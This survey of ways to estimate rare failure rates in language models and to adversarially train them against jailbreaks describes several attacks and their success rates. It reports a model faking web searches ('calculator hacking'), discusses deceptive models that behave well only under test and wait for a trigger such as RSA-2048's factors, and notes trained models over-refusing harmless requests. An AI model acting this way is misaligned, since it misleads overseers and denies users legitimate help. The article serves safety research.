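These methods are hard to compare because they come from separate papers with different models, behaviours and measures of success. PosteriorBench, the benchmark by Xun and colleagues, tests many of them on the same tasks. Measuring coverage requires a large supply of real failures, so the researchers took 20 short opening questions from real chatbot conversations and drew 50 million responses to each from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model. This produced one billion responses, each at most 50 tokens long.

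They labelled every response for seven behaviours that a simple text search can detect: swearing, Chinese characters, em dashes, goblins, mentions of ChatGPT, a word repeated three times in a row, and phrases of the form "it's not X, it's Y". These stand in for broader unwanted behaviours. For each behaviour, they chose the prompts with the lowest, median and highest risk among those with at least 500 examples. This gave 21 tasks, in which the probability of the behaviour ranged from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹.

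Each method has to build a sampler for one prompt and one behaviour. The sampler must show the behaviour in at least 10% of its responses, and each response may take at most twice as much compute as one from the original model. The benchmark then scores coverage on 250 real examples that the method has not seen, and realism on the sampler's own responses. It measures the compute used to build the sampler in inferences. Generating a response, calculating its probability and taking one training step on it each count as one inference.

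The low-compute methods were system prompts and steering. In the most elaborate version, another language model wrote up to 131,072 candidate system prompts, and the program selected the best one or used a mixture of 16. These methods improved little after about 100,000 inferences and stayed far from the true distribution. Plain fine-tuning draws responses from the original model, keeps the ones that show the behaviour and trains a copy of the model on them. It kept improving with more compute and caught up with the low-compute methods after about a million inferences. More sophisticated training methods, including one that learns a twist function, almost never beat plain fine-tuning with the same compute. On the rarest behaviours, these methods had too few examples to learn from.

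The samplers' answers to one question illustrate what the scores mean. The model was asked what "get sandbagged" means, and the behaviour was swearing, which the model does about 6 times in 100,000 on this question.

| Sampler | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Example of its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on real examples | 3.1 | 4.3 | A normal definition that contains a swear word |
| Selected system prompt | 25.1 | 25.2 | A hostile outburst |
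| Steering | 50.0 (the cap) | 47.3 | Run-together nonsense |

The model's real failures on this question are mostly ordinary explanations with one bad word, so a developer who studied only the hostile outbursts would look for the wrong problem. A reverse KL of 25 means that a typical bad output from the sampler is tens of billions of times more common in its sample than among the model's own failures.

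Choosing the system prompt that produces the behaviour most often makes this worse. When the task was to write em dashes in a book review, that rule selected a prompt that used them to mark section headings. The prompt produced em dashes 99% of the time, but the model normally uses them within sentences. A rule that also considered the model's own probabilities selected a prompt that asked for em dashes in normal prose. That prompt worked only 17% of the time but had less than half the reverse KL. Mixing several prompts improved coverage with little effect on realism. Blending a sampler with the original model, as Angell and colleagues do, improved both coverage and realism.

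Xun and colleagues also used the samplers to estimate the probability of each behaviour from 960 draws. The best system prompts and mixtures were typically wrong by a factor of 20 to 90, and most samplers that needed more than 960 draws gave estimates that were too low. Fine-tuning at its largest budget, about 3.7 million inferences, was wrong by a factor of about four. But three quarters of those inferences are plain draws from the original model. Even on the rarest task, those draws would contain about 28 real examples, and counting them would give the probability to within about 20%. Building the sampler was therefore a waste of effort for a single estimate on a single prompt. It is worthwhile only if the tester needs many more examples of the behaviour afterwards, or if one sampler works for many prompts, as the steered models of Angell and colleagues do.

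Xun and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they tried both needs little compute and stays faithful to the true distribution. It is less clear how far this applies to the failures that worry developers most, because goblins and em dashes are much simpler than dangerous advice. A few additional tests suggest that the methods do worse on harder cases. System prompts and steering also stayed far from the true distribution on two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters. Every method did worse than on the main tasks when sampling full-length responses in which the small model encouraged suicide or claimed to have a body. This is partly because KL adds up over tokens, so longer responses get higher scores even if the sampler is no worse at each step.

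Some of the rules also disadvantage particular methods. The benchmark gives methods only a yes or no for each response, which excludes Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo and any other method that needs a graded score. Xun and colleagues defend this by arguing that most unwanted behaviours have no such score. The 10% requirement is harder to justify for risk estimation, because a sampler that produces bad outputs in only 1% of draws, but in the right proportions, would still need only about a hundredth as many draws as plain sampling to measure a one-in-10,000 risk.

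Steering met the requirement on only 12 of the 21 tasks, and its success depended more on the behaviour than on how rare it was. Across the 108 pairs of prompt and behaviour with enough examples, steering always met the requirement for swearing, em dashes, Chinese characters and repeated words, and never for goblins, ChatGPT or "it's not X, it's Y". Refusing a harmful request may be unusually easy to steer, since removing a single direction in the activations is often enough to stop a model from refusing. That would explain why Angell and colleagues got good results with a method that does poorly here. A tester therefore can't assume steering will work on a new behaviour without first checking it against some real failures.

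## From failures found to an estimate of risk

Input search can show that a model fails on some prompt, and output sampling can show how often it fails on a given one. Estimating population risk also requires knowing how likely each prompt is, because the risk is the sum of D(x) × Q(x) over all prompts, where D(x) is the probability of the prompt and Q(x) is its query risk, the probability that the model fails on it. Suppose a search finds a prompt that has a query risk of 0.5 and accounts for one in ten million queries. That prompt alone contributes 5 × 10⁻⁸ to the population risk, so the total is at least that high, but it could be far higher.

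### Turning a prompt search into a probability

One way to study the prompts separately is to remove the randomness from the outputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) set the temperature to zero, so each prompt always gets the same output and every query risk is either 0 or 1. The population risk is then the share of the prompt distribution that triggers the target output. In their tests, the target was a single token, and the prompts were random strings in eight styles, such as hexadecimal characters, Spanish words and Python code.

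Wu and Hilton compared two families of methods. One family applies importance sampling to prompts, whereas other researchers apply it to outputs. These methods favour likely triggers and correct for the bias with importance weights. One version adjusts the probability of each token in the prompt separately. The other takes a random walk through whole prompts, choosing its steps much as the gradient-guided search of Zou and colleagues does. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an estimator this way if the tester can calculate the weights. A search that just returns the best prompt it found can't be used like this, because nobody knows how likely it was to pick that prompt.

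The activation extrapolation methods estimate risk without looking for triggers. They run the model on ordinary prompts, record its activations just before it chooses a token, and estimate how often such activations would lead to the target token. The better version splits each recorded activation into two parts and assumes that the parts vary independently. It can then combine any first part with any second part, so 65,536 prompts give about 4.3 billion artificial activations. These methods could work where searching can't. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that gives a particular hash is infeasible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy because the outputs behave like random numbers.

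Wu and Hilton tested the methods on models with one, two and four layers, far smaller than any chatbot. The target tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and each method could run the model 65,536 times. They computed the reference probabilities from about 4.3 billion ordinary random samples. Importance sampling did best, followed by the method that recombines activations. A simpler extrapolation, which fits a bell curve to the target token's score, was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

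This ranking depends partly on how the errors are scored. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, Wu and Hilton's score is

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

The penalty is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, 6.7 for one ten times too low, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Many estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that someone testing a real model doesn't have the true probabilities. They introduce a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the tester choose how much more to penalise an underestimate than an overestimate.

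Without the adjustment, the importance sampling estimates often collapsed to zero for the rarest tokens, because the search had found no trigger. When the scoring penalised underestimates and overestimates about equally, a new method that samples activations in stages beat all the older ones on the one-layer and four-layer models. On the two-layer model it tied with an older method that recombines activations. The older method did better than the new one when underestimates were penalised much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. A tester looking for catastrophic behaviour might prefer a method that overestimates, but one with limited time to investigate alarms might not.

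The new method's advantage is mostly on the rarest tokens, whose reference values are least certain. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion draws.

### A ladder of rising severity

RareTrap, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimates the risk from full-length responses across a distribution of prompts. It needs no access to the tested model beyond sending prompts and reading the answers. To define the distribution, the program draws 200 random numbers, and a fixed formula turns them into 40 points in the space where a small surrogate model represents its tokens. Replacing each point with the nearest token gives a prompt. The prompts may not make sense, but each has a definite probability.

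The behaviour must also have a numerical severity. In one set of tests this was the length of the response, and a response of 20,000 tokens or more counted as bad because it wastes computing power. The program then climbs towards that target:

1. It sends 1,000 random prompts and sets a threshold at the length reached by the longest 10% of responses.
2. It makes random changes to the 100 prompts behind those responses, rejecting any change that takes the response back below the threshold, until it has 1,000 prompts above it.
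3. It sets a higher threshold at the top 10% of the new set and repeats the process until it reaches the target.

Each completed step contributes a factor of 0.1, and the last factor is the share of the final set that reaches the target. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds on the way to 20,000 tokens were 878, 1,719 and 8,118. About a third of the final set reached the target, which gives

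0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

or about one prompt in 3,000. This took 3,700 evaluations, and the same number of plain draws would have produced about one such response.

The paper reports that RareTrap can work with as few as 200 evaluations, but only when at least 20 of the first 200 prompts trigger the behaviour, in which case the program stops and counts them. That happened in 16 of the 40 tests on open models. The rarer cases took between 1,900 and 3,700 evaluations. In the four settings where the researchers also used plain sampling, the two methods agreed.

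The estimates depend heavily on the surrogate. Nemotron Nano 9B wrote at least 20,000 tokens for 54.5% of the prompts built from its own token space, but for only 0.93% of those built from Qwen3-0.6B's. The researchers therefore warn against treating the results as rates in deployment. A safety filter used by Claude's provider blocked 73% of the initial prompts, which suggests that they bear little resemblance to ordinary questions.

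### The same request in other words

Real users also vary their prompts, though usually in more sensible ways. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword 309 of their harmful requests 25 times each, keeping the meaning and making no attempt at an attack. They then estimated the query risk of every version with their steered proposals. Here are the results for a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes:

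| Model | Original wording | Riskiest of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate rose by a factor of about two million. The table compares one wording with the worst of 25, so a typical rewording would make less difference. But the worst wording can account for most of the average risk. If users chose the original and the 25 rewordings equally often, the average risk on Llama-3.1-8B would be at least 0.28/26, or about 1.1%, even if the model never failed on the other 25 versions. That is over 80,000 times the estimate for the original wording.

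Plain sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produce harmful outputs quickly. It can't confirm the lowest estimates, because at a query risk of 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, 10,000 plain draws have only about a 0.1% chance of containing a harmful output. The factor of two million is therefore uncertain, but even if the original wording's true risk were as high as one in 10,000, the worst rewording would still be 2,800 times as risky. On another request, the estimated risk for Qwen2.5-7B was exactly zero with the original wording and 0.14 with one rewording. The zero means only that the proposal's samples contained no harmful output.

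### Forecasting the worst prompt

Testers can estimate the query risk of a few thousand prompts, but users will send billions. Jones and colleagues use a small set of prompts to forecast the highest query risk in a much larger set. Their method is based on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

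They convert each query risk into a score, ψ = −log(−log Q), which spreads out the very small probabilities. Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of S(ψ), the share of prompts that score above ψ, tends to fall along a straight line:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the point where S is 1/n. This gives a forecast of the highest score among n prompts:

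ψ_n = −(log n + b)/a

Suppose one prompt in 100 has a query risk above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a query risk above 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, and a straight-line extrapolation shrinks it by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 prompts would have a risk of about 0.2%, the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%, and the worst of a million about 6.5%, or one in 15. A test on 1,000 prompts could therefore warn of a prompt that fails this often, even if the test never produced a bad output.

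Jones and colleagues tried this on questions that a version of Claude had written about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test that estimated query risk by repeated sampling, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the highest risk would exceed one half.

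Angell and colleagues replaced the single sentence with their estimates of the full query risk. They randomly split the 7,725 reworded requests, using 30% to make forecasts and 70% to check them. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a query risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

The forecasts matched the results on the held-out prompts well, but this was an easy test. Each request had 25 rewordings, and nearly every request had some of them in the forecasting set, so the held-out prompts were mostly new wordings of requests already in that set. The held-out set was also only 2.3 times as large as the forecasting set.

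The method did worse on real conversations. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They measured the probability that a response began with an offensive word, and the method underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models they tested.

A forecast can be too low because the test set is missing a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in 10,000 is of an especially risky kind, a test set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of a million prompts will contain about 100. The fitted line then describes only the ordinary prompts. Even if no kind of prompt is missing, a forecast can be too low when the risk of the worst prompts rises faster than a straight line.

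Schwarzer and Niekum make forecasts more accurate by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly divide a large collection of prompts into a small set and a large one, forecast the worst risks in the large set from the small one, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. They use only the changes that lower a prompt's risk, so that the model doesn't become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a game where the model has to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The training can't be expected to help with kinds of prompt missing from the original collection.

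### Extrapolating from a less safe version of the model

Testers can also keep the prompt fixed and extrapolate from a model in which the failure is common, rather than extrapolating to more prompts. Developers often have such a model, for instance a version from before safety training or a copy with weakened refusals. One approach is to sample from several mixtures of this model and the safer one, measure how often each mixture fails, and extend the trend to the safer model.

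Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, get an estimate from a single set of labelled outputs. They start with an original model M and a version N trained to avoid the failure. For every possible next token u, they calculate how much the training changed its log-probability, and then push the model in the opposite direction:

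log p_α(u) = log p_M(u) + α × [log p_M(u) − log p_N(u)] − log Z_α

The last term makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula gives the safer model at α = −1, the original at α = 0, and a model less safe than the original at higher values.

In their main example, they had trained Qwen3-8B to compare secret codes in the same amount of time for every input. The failure was an ordinary comparison, whose timing can reveal information about the secret. The original and trained models each usually produce no failures in 2,000 draws. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 draws (12%) were failures.

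Extrapolating from this rate also requires a slope, and the 124 failures provide one. As α rises, the probability of each failing output changes at a rate that the program can calculate from the two models' token probabilities. The average of these rates over the sampled failures estimates the slope of the overall failure rate:

d log P(α)/dα = E[d log p_α(y)/dα | y is a failure]

If the failure rate fell by a factor of five with each one-unit decrease in α, it would drop from 12% at α = 4.5 to about 1.7 in 100,000 at α = −1. With a factor of four, it would drop only to 5.9 in 100,000, so a modest error in the slope more than triples the estimate. The method also assumes that the slope stays the same over the whole range. Reichherzer and colleagues observed roughly straight lines in their experiments, but there is no mathematical guarantee of them.

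Of 41 estimates checked against direct counts, 37 were within a factor of three, for failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. Each set of up to about 1,000 labelled outputs replaced up to hundreds of thousands of plain draws, although choosing α also required thousands of unlabelled samples.

The extrapolation was most useful when the amplified model rarely wrote the failures that mattered. On one coding task, none of the safer model's known failures appeared among the amplified model's. The extrapolated estimate for that task was 1.3 times the direct count, while estimates from importance weights were 60 to 80 times too low. When the amplified model produced the relevant failures, importance weights were usually more accurate, and one extrapolated estimate was five times too high. These results cover one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. The method also requires both models'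 token probabilities, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation measures population risk directly by having a new model answer real conversations from an earlier one. Williams and colleagues tested it on four releases of GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations. Judges looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the real results.

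The forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour where OpenAI also had a set of difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder to recognise. A detector built on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

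However, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. That assumption was hard to beat because many rates had barely changed. The simulation was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had changed by at least half.

The largest error involved "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own real traffic again in the simulated setting. Most of the error remained, so it came mainly from differences between the simulated and real systems, not from a change in what users were asking. With a perfect copy of the real system, the largest error for any kind of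 misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

For failures too rare to appear in the replayed conversations, Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations likely to cause trouble and correcting for the bias, which would be importance sampling over real prompts. This could still miss failures that depend on a new feature, because nobody had used it in the old conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) therefore presents replaying conversations as an addition to red-teaming and targeted tests.

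### When the prompts change

The main objection to all these estimates is that the prompt distribution can change after the test. In the earlier three-prompt example, publishing the riskiest prompt multiplied the population risk by about 315 without any change to the model. Attackers choose prompts according to what works, users bring new tasks to more capable models, and developers change the system instructions and add tools. For many kinds of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found more variation within one model's lifetime than between that model and the next, although updates to the system instructions may explain some of it.

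An estimate still limits how much moderate changes can matter. If no prompt becomes more than c times as common, then

R(D′) ≤ c × R(D)

where D is the old distribution and D′ the new one. This follows from replacing each D′(x) in the sum with the larger number c × D(x). In the three-prompt example, the riskiest prompt became 1,000 times as common, so the risk could not have risen by more than that. A population risk of one in a billion would stay below one in 100,000 as long as no prompt became more than 10,000 times as common.

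The limit doesn't help against an attacker who repeatedly sends a prompt that was very rare in the original distribution, because c is then enormous. Hilton proposes testing on a very broad distribution, which gives every relevant prompt some probability. But each prompt's probability is then tiny, so a useful guarantee requires measuring extremely low risks.

Testers can still compare models without knowing the future traffic, as long as they test all of them on the same stated distribution. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this with school mathematics problems whose details vary. Among models that all answered more than 99.9% correctly, estimated failure rates still differed by a factor of up to 2.4. A developer can likewise test a model on the same distribution before and after an update to see whether a particular failure has become rarer.

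However, a comparison on one distribution may not hold on another. RareTrap reports results for two models tested with the same two surrogates. The choice of surrogate changed the size of the gap between the models on two behaviours, but not which model was more likely to show each one. Qwen3.8-27B was more likely than Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to write at least 20,000 tokens, by a factor of 55 with one surrogate and 13 with the other. Nemotron was more likely to repeat itself, by a factor of 1.2 with one and 7 with the other.

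WildChat can be used to test whether such comparisons hold in real use. Its conversations are available to outside researchers, whereas developers usually can't share their users' private conversations, as OpenAI notes. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models answer 100,000 WildChat conversations each and compared the results with the models' behaviour after release. The rates estimated from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for rates estimated from recent private traffic. Predictions based on WildChat of which of two models would misbehave less in real use were correct 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

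## Training on prompts that a search has found

In adversarial training, developers train a model on the prompts that a search has found. After each round of training, they search again for prompts on which the updated model still fails. OpenAI did this on a very large scale when it used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

### A search inside a training loop

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, write the goal as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it. In terms of query risk, it is

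min_θ E_{x∼H} [ max_{x′∈A(x)} Q_θ(x′) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, H is a distribution of harmful requests, and A(x) is the set of prompts an attacker could make from request x, for instance by rewording it or adding text. The inner maximum is the worst-case risk over A(x), and the outer step looks for weights that make the average of these worst cases as low as possible. Nobody can do either step exactly, so a search stands in for the maximum and a limited number of training updates for the minimum. One round goes roughly like this:

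1. A prompt search looks for versions of a harmful request that the current model will answer, and the program keeps the ones that work.
2. The program pairs each of these prompts with a refusal, such as "Sorry, I can't help with that", and adjusts the weights to make the refusal more probable. Some methods also make the harmful answer less probable.
3. It mixes in ordinary prompts and trains the model to keep answering them as before.
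4. The search starts again on the updated model, because many of the old prompts no longer work.

Searching over text is slow, because the program has to try many candidates for each prompt it keeps. A faster method is to change the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that the model converts the prompt's tokens into. The program can shift these numbers in whatever direction makes a harmful answer more likely. Latent adversarial training does the same to activations deeper in the model.

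Training on shifted embeddings helps against some real prompts, even though the shifted numbers usually match no text that anyone could type. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) found in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that it cut the success rate of gradient-guided text attacks on Llama-3-8B from 39% to 4%.

### Failures the search did not find

The loop fixes the failures its search finds. A model trained this way may refuse an elaborate optimised attack but still comply when someone puts the request in the past tense or translates it into a less common language. Hu and colleagues trace this to the training data. However thoroughly the program searches around each training prompt, a fixed set of prompts covers little of what people could ask.

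They argue that training should aim at what they call the population robust risk:

R_pop(θ) = E_{(x,y)∼q} [ max_{δ∈Δ} L_θ(x + δ, y) ]

Here, q is the distribution of prompts and harmful responses in natural text, δ is a shift in the prompt's embeddings, and Δ is the set of shifts the search may use. The loss L_θ is high when the model is likely to give the harmful response y and unlikely to refuse. Unlike the population risk R(D), the full expression takes the loss at each prompt's worst nearby variation. Ordinary adversarial training replaces the average over q with an average over a fixed data set.

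Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), samples new prompts instead. It starts from 100 harmful behaviours in a public benchmark, each with a response that begins to comply. For each response, a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, generates 1,000 prompts that could have come before it. The model under test answers them, a judge scores the answers, and the program keeps the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour, or 1,600 overall. It then shifts the embeddings of each prompt to make the harmful response more likely, and trains the model to refuse anyway. A penalty computed on ordinary conversations limits how far the model drifts.

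The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. The first three columns of figures give the share of 100 other harmful requests on which an attack succeeded. The last column gives the share of XSTest's 250 harmless questions that the model answered. These questions superficially resemble harmful ones.

| Training | Random letter changes | Diffusion-written prompts | Any of five attacks | Safe questions answered |
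|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| Shifted embeddings only | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| New prompts only | 88% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
| Both (DAT) | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

Training on shifted embeddings and training on new prompts each left a large gap in a different place. The best earlier method in the comparison had a combined rate of 77%. On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT had a rate of 18%, compared with 75% for the next best method.

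Raising the number of training prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of diffusion-written attacks from 54% to 22%. A model trained on the 16 best of the 1,000 candidates resisted 78% of these attacks, compared with 39% for a model trained on the 16 worst. This comparison mainly shows that a model learns more from prompts it fails on, because both sets came from the same diffusion model and differed in how well they worked. Hu and colleagues instead take it as evidence that training prompts have to come from the natural distribution of harmful requests.

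### What the bound assumes

Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on how far their training objective can be from the population robust risk. If the loss always lies between −M and M, and the diffusion model's prompts differ from natural ones by at most ε on average, then

|R_pop(θ) − R_diff(θ)| ≤ 2Mε

where R_diff is the same risk computed with the diffusion model's prompts. The difference ε is a total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. With ε = 0.1, the two risks are within 0.2M of each other. With ε = 1, the bound is 2M, which is true of any two averages of numbers between −M and M.

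The bound therefore depends on ε, which the experiments do not measure. The loss is a difference of log-probabilities, which is unbounded unless limits are imposed. The program also departs from the theorem by taking its harmful responses from a benchmark of 100 behaviours and by discarding 98.4% of the prompts that the diffusion model writes. The theorem is a reason to expect better prompt models to help, but it guarantees nothing about the trained models.

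The strongest attack in the tests also used the same technique that produced the training prompts, though on different requests. A later check suggests that this made the results look better than they were. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested the released DAT models with their own tools, the attacks' combined success rate was 44% on Qwen, compared with 18% in the original tests, and 47% on Llama, compared with 36%. Most of the difference came from one attack, PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. Its success rate on Qwen rose from 0% to 35%. DAT clearly improved both models, but the reported size of the improvement depended on how good the testers' search was.

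### Recovering after a bad start

Training on refusals mostly changes how an answer begins. Suppose a model starts to comply with a harmful request with probability c, and then turns back with probability r. If it never produces harm after opening with a refusal, the query risk is

Q = c × (1 − r)

Ordinary refusal training lowers c, the chance that the model starts a harmful answer. If c is one in 1,000 and r, the chance that the model recovers after starting one, is zero, the risk per query is one in 1,000. Raising r to 90% would cut that risk to one in 10,000. Recovery matters even more when an attacker can write the first words of the answer, which some interfaces allow, because c is then effectively 1.

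Akhondzadeh and colleagues show that a training loss computed only on a fixed refusal can't determine r. Two models can assign the refusal the same probabilities, and so have the same loss, even if one always switches to refusing after a compliant opening and the other never does. The proof assumes that a model's behaviour can vary independently at different points in an answer. A real network uses the same weights at every point, so learning to refuse at the start may carry over to later points, but the loss doesn't ensure this.

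Their alternative, Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD), trains the model on its own bad answers. In each round, the program runs about 228,000 attack attempts on the current model. The model then answers a successful attack prompt. If the judge scores the answer as harmful, the program runs a frozen copy of the model at each token position in that answer. The copy sees the original request without the attack, followed by the same partial answer, and training moves the model's next-token probabilities towards the copy's. The copy usually refuses the plain request, so even midway through a harmful answer it tends to favour words that lead back to a refusal. For Llama, the copy also received an instruction stating that the request was harmful.

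If the copy turns back from a partial answer w with probability r₀, the trained model's probability r satisfies

|r − r₀| ≤ √(K/2)

where K is the KL divergence between the ways the two models would continue from w. With r₀ = 95% and K = 0.02, the trained model turns back at least 85% of the time. Once K reaches 2, the bound says nothing, and K adds up over all the remaining tokens. The bound is also no help where the copy itself would carry on complying.

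Here are the results from Akhondzadeh and colleagues, again on 100 requests that were not in the training set:

| Model and training | Any of five attacks | 1,000 plain samples | Safe questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 100% | 29% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 44% | 1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASD | 14% | 1% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT then ASD | 1% | 0% | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 100% | 37% | 80% |
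| Llama-3-8B, DAT | 47% | 0% | 42% |
| Llama-3-8B, ASD | 8% | 5% | 44% |

The 8% for Llama is somewhat optimistic, because it comes from the seventh of ten rounds, which the researchers chose for its low score on these same requests. The last two rounds scored 14% and 16%, still far below DAT, with about as many safe questions refused. The comparison is less clean on Qwen, because the ASD model also refused many more safe questions than the DAT model.

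To test whether recovery explains the improvement, the researchers made each model continue from the first few tokens of a harmful answer. On Qwen, the DAT model stopped explicitly refusing within eight forced tokens and mostly produced broken text, such as one word repeated over and over. The ASD model still refused or changed direction much of the time. For example, after an opening that promised a script for secretly tracking people's locations, it wrote that it was joking and that this would be illegal.

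ASD had no such advantage on Llama. After eight forced tokens, both models complied 9% of the time, and the DAT model explicitly refused 16% of the time, compared with 6% for the ASD model. Better recovery therefore can't be the whole reason for ASD's lower attack success. Part of the reason may be that ASD keeps collecting new attacks on the model as it changes, whereas DAT trains on prompts collected beforehand.

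The ASD-trained Llama's most common remaining failure was answering harmful requests that no attack had altered. When the researchers sent each request unchanged 1,000 times, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 5% of the requests, even though its training had included unchanged requests.

### The cost in refused questions

All of these methods made the models refuse many harmless requests. After ASD, Qwen refused 68% of the safe XSTest questions that use a word with both a violent and a harmless meaning, up from 8%. When asked how to terminate a Python process, it labelled the request inappropriate before giving the commands. XSTest consists of questions that are easy to mistake for harmful ones, so an ordinary user would see such refusals much less often. ASD barely changed scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, so a developer who checked only those tests would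 miss the problem.

Training on harmless prompts alongside the attacks is essential. In a one-round experiment on Llama, the model answered 76% of safe questions after ASD with harmless prompts, and none after ASD without them. Attacks on the model trained without them succeeded on only 1% of requests, but a model can also resist attacks by refusing everything. Attack success rates are therefore comparable only between models that are about equally willing to answer safe questions.

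### Lowering an estimate instead

Adversarial training requires examples of failure to train on. Wu and Hilton argue that it is a special case of estimating the probability of failure and training the model to lower that estimate. Any estimate that changes smoothly with the model's weights works, because the training program can then calculate which way to adjust them.

To see why adversarial training is a special case, take an estimate of population risk by importance sampling over prompts:

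R̂(θ) = (1/N) × Σ_i w_i · Q_θ(x_i), where w_i = D(x_i) / q(x_i)

Here q is the distribution that the search draws prompts from. Lowering R̂ means lowering the query risk on the sampled prompts. A prompt on which the model never fails contributes nothing, so the model trains only on the failures. This is adversarial training, except that common prompts count for more. If the search finds no failures, the estimate is zero and training has nothing to lower. Wu and Hilton's other family of methods, which extrapolate from the model's activations, can give an estimate above zero even when the sample contains no failures. As the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* points out, these methods do not correspond to any kind of red-teaming, so training to lower their estimates could reduce failures that no search would find.

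The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives an example of how training could lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of catastrophe is (1/100)^20, or 10⁻⁴⁰. No search would ever find such an output, but each feature is easy to observe on its own. Training that halved how often each feature was active would cut the estimate by a factor of about a million.

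### Does the search really run dry?

The experiments with ASD show it happening. In the first round on Qwen, the attacks succeeded 32,894 times. By the fifth round they succeeded 11 times, on 9 of the 100 behaviours. A comparison model that the researchers trained on written refusals reached zero successes in 227,944 attempts after three rounds, and they stopped there because nothing remained to train on. Yet that model still gave harmful answers to 2% of the test requests when they sampled each one 1,000 times. (It also answered only 3.6% of safe questions.)

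A search that has stopped finding prompts can often be restarted, though. Gradient-guided attacks found nothing on the DAT version of Qwen during training, but PAIR found 130 successful prompts. Training on shifted embeddings doesn't stall in the same way, because its loss depends on the probability of a harmful answer, which the program can lower before any such answer has appeared. The argument is strongest for failures that are both very rare and unlike anything in the training data, because the program then has neither an example of the harmful answer nor a search that comes close to one.

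The Alignment Research Center is most concerned about models with hidden intentions. A model that behaved well only when it suspected a test might pass every test a red team could devise. It would still have a small chance of mistaking a test for real use. The centre argues that even a rough estimate could detect this chance, because a harmless model would be far less likely to take a complicated catastrophic action by accident.

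A former researcher at the centre replies in a LessWrong post that such a model could wait for a signal as hard to guess as the earlier hash-based trigger. One example is the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number chosen to be extremely hard to factorise. Even a perfect estimate would then be too small to guide training.

### Are the estimates good enough to train on?

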